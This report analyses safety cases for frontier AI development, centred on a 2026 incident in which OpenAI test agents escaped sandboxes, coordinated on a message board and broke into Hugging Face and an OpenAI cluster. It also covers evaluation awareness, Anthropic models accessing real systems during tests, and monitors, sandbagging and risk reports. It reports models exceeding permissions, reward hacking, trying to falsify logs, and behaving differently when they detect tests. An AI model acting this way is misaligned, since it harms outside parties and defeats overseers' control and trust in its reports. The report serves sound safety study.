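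Copies of the same model behaved differently. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left the message board. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped, but resumed after another agent posted "GO". A safety claim about a model therefore has to hold for the worst of thousands of runs. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such an attack, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would start it, and others could then join.

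### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages in the package service, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
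| 4–7 July | Made the service crash through heavy use | Responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

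On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI received an alert about the agents' attack on its own systems. Responders then found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

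Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In safety-case terms, each was a defeater for the claim that sandboxed agents could not reach the internet or one another. That claim was false by late May. In July the responders repaired the flaws they had found, but the leaders of the response did not understand why the message board mattered, and nobody withdrew the claim. Cruise's managers made a similar mistake when they kept their cars on the road after the dragging.

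OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this attack when it improved its monitoring, and the next attack may look different.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models completely than to stop the tests. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another copy in use and stopped it on 29 July. A safety case that relies on an emergency stop needs evidence that the company knows where every copy is running.

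### When the test is the dangerous stage

Staged testing is meant to begin with the safest stage, as when a nuclear plant runs its first tests without nuclear material. An AI model has no such stage, because the model itself is the hazard and is present from the first test.

Driverless-car companies also use safety drivers in the early stages and remove them later. OpenAI did the reverse, giving GPT-5.6 Sol fewer safeguards in the test than it has when customers use it. The research model had no customers. A safety case limited to release would have covered neither the test of GPT-5.6 Sol nor the research model.

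After the incident, OpenAI ran further tests and found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. The number might have been even lower, since fewer agents would have been there to recruit others, but those protections alone might not have prevented the attack.

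The same result makes the test less useful for predicting behaviour after release. If the instructions and surrounding software change behaviour a hundredfold, an unprotected model's conduct is a poor guide to what a customer's agent will do. The scores are also less reliable because an agent could have passed by submitting a flag it had obtained by cheating. The strongest evidence of what the models could do came from the break-in, which nobody had planned as a test.

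The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focused mostly on release. It had two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached High until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but it required safeguards against the risks of development only at Critical. On 7 August, after the incident, the company decided that its next major model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

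### The pause in August and the escape in September

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

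OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work, which reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff correctly linked an alert to a test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it.

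An hour is short compared with the eight days between the agents first running code on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's alert, but software can do a lot in that time. The agents went from one compromised program to control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, without having to wait for a person to be available.

In September another agent escaped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training task and queried a public chatbot, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The escape showed that the work done in August had not been enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links this and other incidents to OpenAI's decision to suspend training and evaluation of its most capable models. In early July OpenAI had repaired the package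 service and restarted its cyber tests within two days, but this time it stopped training while it worked on the sandbox.

### Poor security or capable models

Some critics see the incident as little more than bad security. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed executives months earlier to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Outside researchers also told the reporters that they had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company had at first disregarded their warnings.

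OpenAI's technical report supports much of this criticism. Many separate tests used the same login for the package service, so the agents could leave the first messages there without exploiting a flaw. They later took over a machine through a publicly known weakness in its operating system. A competent human intruder could have used both the shared login and this weakness.

iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* was written by a container specialist who was surprised by how good the agents already were at finding routes that required several flaws in a row. The specialist was not surprised that several flaws could be combined, or that containers (the lightweight form of isolation common in cloud computing) failed to confine the agents.

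That skill is the main counterargument. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and even the company that makes the package service didn't know about the decisive flaws. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their own models got out of tests and attacked outside systems. OpenAI had more incidents, according to Frenkel and colleagues, but the incidents at the other three companies make it hard to blame the problem on OpenAI's carelessness alone.

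Later evidence also suggests that ordinary good practice would not have been enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a rebuilt, offline training environment that the company attacked with its own strongest models. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other. They were still finding such weaknesses after months of work on security, although it is much better for a company to discover them in its own exercise than to learn of them from Hugging Face.

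The agents' skill also does not explain why they attacked anyone. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model tried to probe its surroundings more often as training went on. In one task, a model had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The model took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. Tighter security would not have removed the habit that this reward strengthened. The episode supports the York group's complaint that safety cases for AI start too late, with the finished model.

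Poor security is a strong explanation for the July incident, because OpenAI had evidence by 5 July that its assumptions about the sandbox were wrong. It is a weaker explanation in general, because a sandbox that has contained every model tested so far may still fail to contain a more capable one, even if nobody has changed the sandbox. Developers therefore need to specify which models their evidence about a sandbox covers, and they need new evidence for a more capable model.

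### The September guidelines

OpenAI published its first guidelines for the training stage on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. A framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice was still in progress.

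The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a detailed summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documents have to cover three technical subjects:

- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents check the training tasks for faults that would let a model earn a reward by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, and the company keeps attacking them to find gaps. It stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
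- **Monitoring.** The monitors have to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

The July incident shows why each of these matters. Many agents turned to the message board because their tasks were impossible. Records need to be unalterable because agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors. A developer that uses transcripts as evidence in a safety case first has to establish whether agents altered them.

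The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because it only protects against staff failing to respond to an alert, and staff did respond to that one. The August rule about proving a false alarm is better protection against a wrong decision, though it relies on people to carry it out.

After the team writes the safety case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must begin its plan for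 pausing every affected run.

The dissent report partly addresses Greenblatt's worry that people who have to argue for safety will deceive themselves. It also resembles the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that an outside expert would write the risk case. The three vetoes make it easier to stop a run, but all three belong to senior managers of a company with products to release. According to Frenkel and colleagues, executives rejected the warnings. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff.

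Mowshowitz also criticises the guidelines for relying on a list of the remaining risks, which is the old difficulty of bounded function. Before May, a list of hazards for this sandbox would probably not have included agents leaving each other notes in a package service. A second criticism is that an attempted escape should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Makers of driverless cars already treat near misses this way, and OpenAI had a near miss on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service.

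The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or release. The guidelines would have required a safety case for the runs in May and June that shaped the research model. They may not have required one for the July tests, which were evaluations.

### Three stages and four layers

OpenAI filled part of this gap on 18 November with a scheme that covers a model from training to release. The scheme, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to OpenAI's employees, and external deployment to everyone else. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

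Four layers of protection apply throughout. Alignment means training the model to behave well of its own accord. Sandboxing limits what it can reach. Blocking safeguards stop particular requests or actions. Monitoring checks the model's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour so that people or software can step in. In July, the sandbox had provided nearly all of the protection.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During research it does not yet know how well aligned a model is, so it depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Frontier training runs in virtual machines with no live internet access, behind network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. When employees start using the model for real work, it needs access to real files and tools, so sandboxing offers less protection. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and the controls built into the product, which matter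 most once customers have the model. It also monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model's work stops automatically if monitors detect that it has reached the internet during training. It also reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds does not include the time people take to decide to give the order, which is where time was lost in June and July.

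The scheme corrects July's error by isolating the model most tightly in the first stage. But the more isolated a sandbox is, the less it resembles the work customers will give the model, which involves live websites, other people's messages and exposed passwords. OpenAI therefore gathers much of its early evidence about alignment in conditions unlike those where it depends on alignment most. Internal deployment can partly fill this gap, since employees give the model real work while the company watches closely. However, employees are not trying to misuse the model, and there are far fewer of them than customers.

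The layers may also fail together. OpenAI accepts that monitoring works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. If a model stopped writing down its intention to cheat, that would weaken both the monitoring and the evidence that the model was well aligned. OpenAI measures how well its models can be monitored during training and again before deployment.

It is also unclear how much others, inside or outside the company, check the judgement made at each stage. OpenAI writes that these decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, and that a committee of its foundation's board has oversight.

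### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's stricter requirements soon affected a product. On the day the September guidelines came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the new model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It had also become more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused after the September escape.

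Both faults matter most when a model has tools, because it then takes more actions that it could misreport than a chatbot does. A user who asks an agent to reorganise a database may have no record of what happened except the agent's own account.

OpenAI planned to train the same base model further, and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company attributes the delay to its new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The decision shows that OpenAI can stop a release because of a test of behaviour, not only a test of dangerous abilities.

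It was not a severe test of the company's resolve. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. A model that customers wanted but the safety team did not would be a harder test. Jain's explanation also compares GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, but that comparison does not show whether the predecessor was safe enough. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it would be useful to know how often the model deceives users or exceeds its permissions, and why OpenAI considers that rate acceptable.

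### What outsiders can check

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full safety case for any model or training run by early December 2026. It has published the guidelines, the three-stage scheme and long accounts of what went wrong. Outsiders can therefore judge its method but not its arguments, so they cannot review a safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra as Barrett and colleagues did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

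On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that will give more access to four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the plan for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

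These would make good sub-claims for a safety case because evidence could count against each of them. A single confirmed attempt would refute the third. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than Altman's promise in September that evaluators would have the same access as employees.

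Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, and at the first level they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They leave open who would enforce this.

The agreed levels would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is a convenient single number, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also does not measure the effect of tools, so a model would have the same perplexity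 with or without a browser and a set of passwords.

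## When models misjudge whether they are being tested

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. A test result supports a claim about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. A language model may not, because it can recognise a test from details in its prompt and its tools' output, such as invented company names and convenient obstacles. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". A brake cannot detect that it is on a test rig, and an autopilot receives only a fixed set of sensor readings, none of which describes the purpose of the flight. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model can come to treat tests differently without anybody intending it to.

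The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, warns that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. According to the OECD, the report attributes this to inflated test results and to test environments that differ from the real world. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can tell tests from real-world use and behave differently in each.

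A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *t* when it treats a task as a test and *d* when it treats the task as real. It treats a share *r* of tests as tests, and mistakes a share *m* of real tasks for tests. Then:

misbehaviour rate in tests − rate in deployment = (*r* − *m*)(*t* − *d*).

If the model suspects a test in 80% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise, its rate of misbehaviour will be 2.8% in tests and 9.1% in deployment. The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real tasks (*r* = *m*) or if it misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test (*t* = *d*). Tests also differ from real work in other ways, which the formula leaves out.

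### Can models tell the difference?

In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

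*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Two of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions changed. The choice of transcripts matters a lot. In one comparison, all the models rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models.

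Both studies asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the results show what a model can recognize when prompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model notices unprompted. This relies on the untested assumption that the model answers honestly.

To find out what models notice unprompted, developers read their reasoning or examine their internal activity. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card barely addresses whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. OpenAI's system card also reports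 more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within a few months.

Reading only a model's written reasoning will miss some cases where it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers can detect a signal of this awareness inside open models even before fine-tuning, and that the signal does not always match what the models write.

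### Experiments that change the model's belief

Recognising a test affects a safety case only if it changes what the model does. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to withhold or distort information relevant to its task, and such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. When the researchers then edited the model's reasoning, removing signs that it suspected a test increased covert actions and adding such signs reduced them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges.

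Anthropic has suppressed its models' internal signal that they are being tested. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Ivanov. In Claude Mythos Preview, it made the model more likely to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*.

The simplest experiment took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice (2026) calls it very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

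In all these experiments, the models behaved better when they suspected a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI recently found the opposite. They compared how six models behaved in a test of respect for warnings and in similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

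The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because a warning in a file can look like a planted instruction. The test matched real cases only approximately, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them.

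A developer cannot correct for a model recognising tests by adding a standard safety margin, because the error can go either way. A perfect score is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a test it based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

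### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Models can also mistake real systems for a test. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released models.

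| Model | Runs | How it explained the real systems | What stopped it in Anthropic's replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A simulated internet | A plain statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | 1 | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A thought, inserted into its reasoning, that the system was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
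| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | No replays |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that the systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It instead judged the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, since it found no coordination, concealment or goals beyond the task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

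The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its most harmful plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

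The fault, at least in Mythos 5, was therefore more than a false belief. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. A safety case that relies on a model stopping when it recognises a real system would have failed for both models, for different reasons.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. But in replays of that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty, however, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its run, but another misconfiguration prevented it from doing so.

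Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of the incidents. In its June system card, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour roughly level with Opus 4.8's. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake, so the test cannot show how often the newer models would take such actions against real systems. The software that runs the test also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates.

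Anthropic did not find a single cause, but training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, and models sometimes excused reckless actions there by saying a website was fake. Anthropic also trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It doubted the tasks' quality, and employees found the version without them more usable, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

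### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes anonymised real conversations and has different models continue them, while another model simulates their tools' responses. A more capable model may notice inconsistencies in those responses, so it can recognise a test that convinced earlier models.

Anthropic's incidents also show a drawback of realistic tests, which is that a model that cannot tell them from real work can mistake real work for a test. In the formula, realism closes the gap between test and deployment but does not reduce *t*, so a model that considers harm acceptable in a simulation would still be dangerous. Using the live internet makes a test more realistic but exposes other people to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave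 Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues want developers to publish how often models recognise tests alongside the test results. A developer could go further and refuse to move a model to the next stage if it recognised more than a set share of tests. Anthropic set a partial precedent in October 2025, when it chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios because the model often identified them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025), though it still released the model.

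It is unclear how often a model should be allowed to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless is safer to rely on than one that recognises a fifth of them and hides its worst behaviour in those. A limit that counts only the recognition a model states openly could also encourage developers to train the model to stop mentioning tests, even if it still recognises them. It would be more useful to limit how much a model's behaviour changes when testers suppress or induce its suspicion of being tested, but the tools for changing that suspicion inside a model are still imprecise.

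Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should act consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test. If training achieved this, it would no longer matter whether the model recognized a test. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to verify that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, check that the task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out not to be sealed, but it may not be enough by itself. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

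Measuring behaviour after release avoids the problem of artificial tests, but any harm it detects has already happened. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done next. Monitors can also repeat the model's mistake of treating a real situation as a test. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The same monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

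OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors that keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI plans to make the audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. They can reveal a failure before customers encounter it, but they do not show how often the conditions that cause it will arise in real use.

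## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic once expected to justify its most dangerous models with safety cases. Since 2025 it has published risk reports instead, in which it estimates how much danger its models pose without having to show that the danger is below a set level. The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of these reports, often with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

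### Three sketches from 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and attached commitments to each level, some of which took the form of safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of arguments that a safety case for a model at the fourth level, ASL-4, might use.

The imagined developer cannot make an inability argument, because its tests have not ruled out that the model could cause a catastrophe. The tests also have not ruled out sabotage. The model might insert subtle flaws into an organisation's work over many separate tasks, behave well only until release, or undermine the monitoring and testing that its developer uses it for. The developer therefore has to show that its tests work even if the model is trying to defeat them.

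In one sketch, the developer searches the model's internal activity for patterns that correspond to concepts such as deception or a harmful plan. Software ends any session in which one of the most worrying patterns appears, and the developer withdraws the model if this happens more than a handful of times. To check for hidden abilities, the developer alters the internal activity so that the model treats a task first as a test and then as unmonitored work, and compares the scores. The developer also tries the whole method on three models that researchers deliberately made misaligned.

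All the evidence in the sketch was hypothetical, and Anthropic assumed the experiments would turn out well. Even so, it wrote that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds" in dealing with sabotage. It set no target for acceptable risk. One difficulty is that a model misaligned by accident may not resemble the three that researchers made misaligned on purpose.

### From sketches to regular reports

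When Anthropic published the sketches, it had committed to defining ASL-4 before any model triggered ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4, although the 2023 version had promised a definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the current one contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current version did not contain the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised.

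That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried a different format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible duties under the policy. They estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its conclusion extended to future models within a stated scope.

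Version 3.0 of the policy has required Anthropic to produce risk reports regularly since 24 February 2026. The first came out that month and the second in August. Anthropic also publishes separate assessments of particular models, including a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

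### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's latest report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most formal of the three and comes closest to a safety case.

That section is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic assesses both internal and external use, and considers a catastrophe less likely from external use than from internal use. Its staff give the models a great deal of access. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. A misaligned agent in that position could plant a flaw, deliberately do safety research badly, or try to copy a model's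 weights to another company's servers.

Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| The models have severe, unknown misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
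| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The list of threats is good enough | Asserted without a likelihood |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

Like DeepMind's plan for controlling its agents, the report treats reversible and irreversible harm differently. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning software examines a model's actions afterward. The measures that can block an action in time include security around the weights, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's incidents with misconfigured tests show that a sandbox can fail without any model breaking out of it.

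A separate category is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse than it could across a large amount of work. No single action has to look suspicious, so blocking suspicious actions does little to prevent it.

For each kind of misalignment, the argument amounts to multiplying three probabilities:

risk = P(model is misaligned in this way) × P(it attempts a catastrophe and is able to cause one) × P(safeguards fail).

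Anthropic's verbal ratings leave the result very uncertain. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop it, then the chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the figure is 2%. Multiplying by the middle probability could bring either figure below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues used as an example threshold, or leave it above.

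### Which steps are measurements

Developers can measure a model's covert abilities with tasks like DeepMind's stealth tests, and how well their monitoring works with a catch rate like RobotCorp's. Anthropic includes evaluations of its automated monitoring in an appendix. These results depend on the test conditions, but someone else could repeat the tests and get a different number.

The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" depends more on judgement. Anthropic gives four reasons for it. Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and its examination of how it trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also tested the models' alignment and judged severe hidden misalignment unlikely given the results. None of these reasons supports "very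 unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are of one another.

How much the alignment tests reduce the chance of hidden misalignment depends on how often a misaligned model would pass them. Suppose the first three reasons leave a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and that a well-aligned model always passes. A pass then reduces the chance to about 11% if a misaligned model would pass half the time, or to about 2% if it would pass one time in ten. Nobody knows the true pass rate, and it would be higher if the model could recognise tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken the argument from earlier models.

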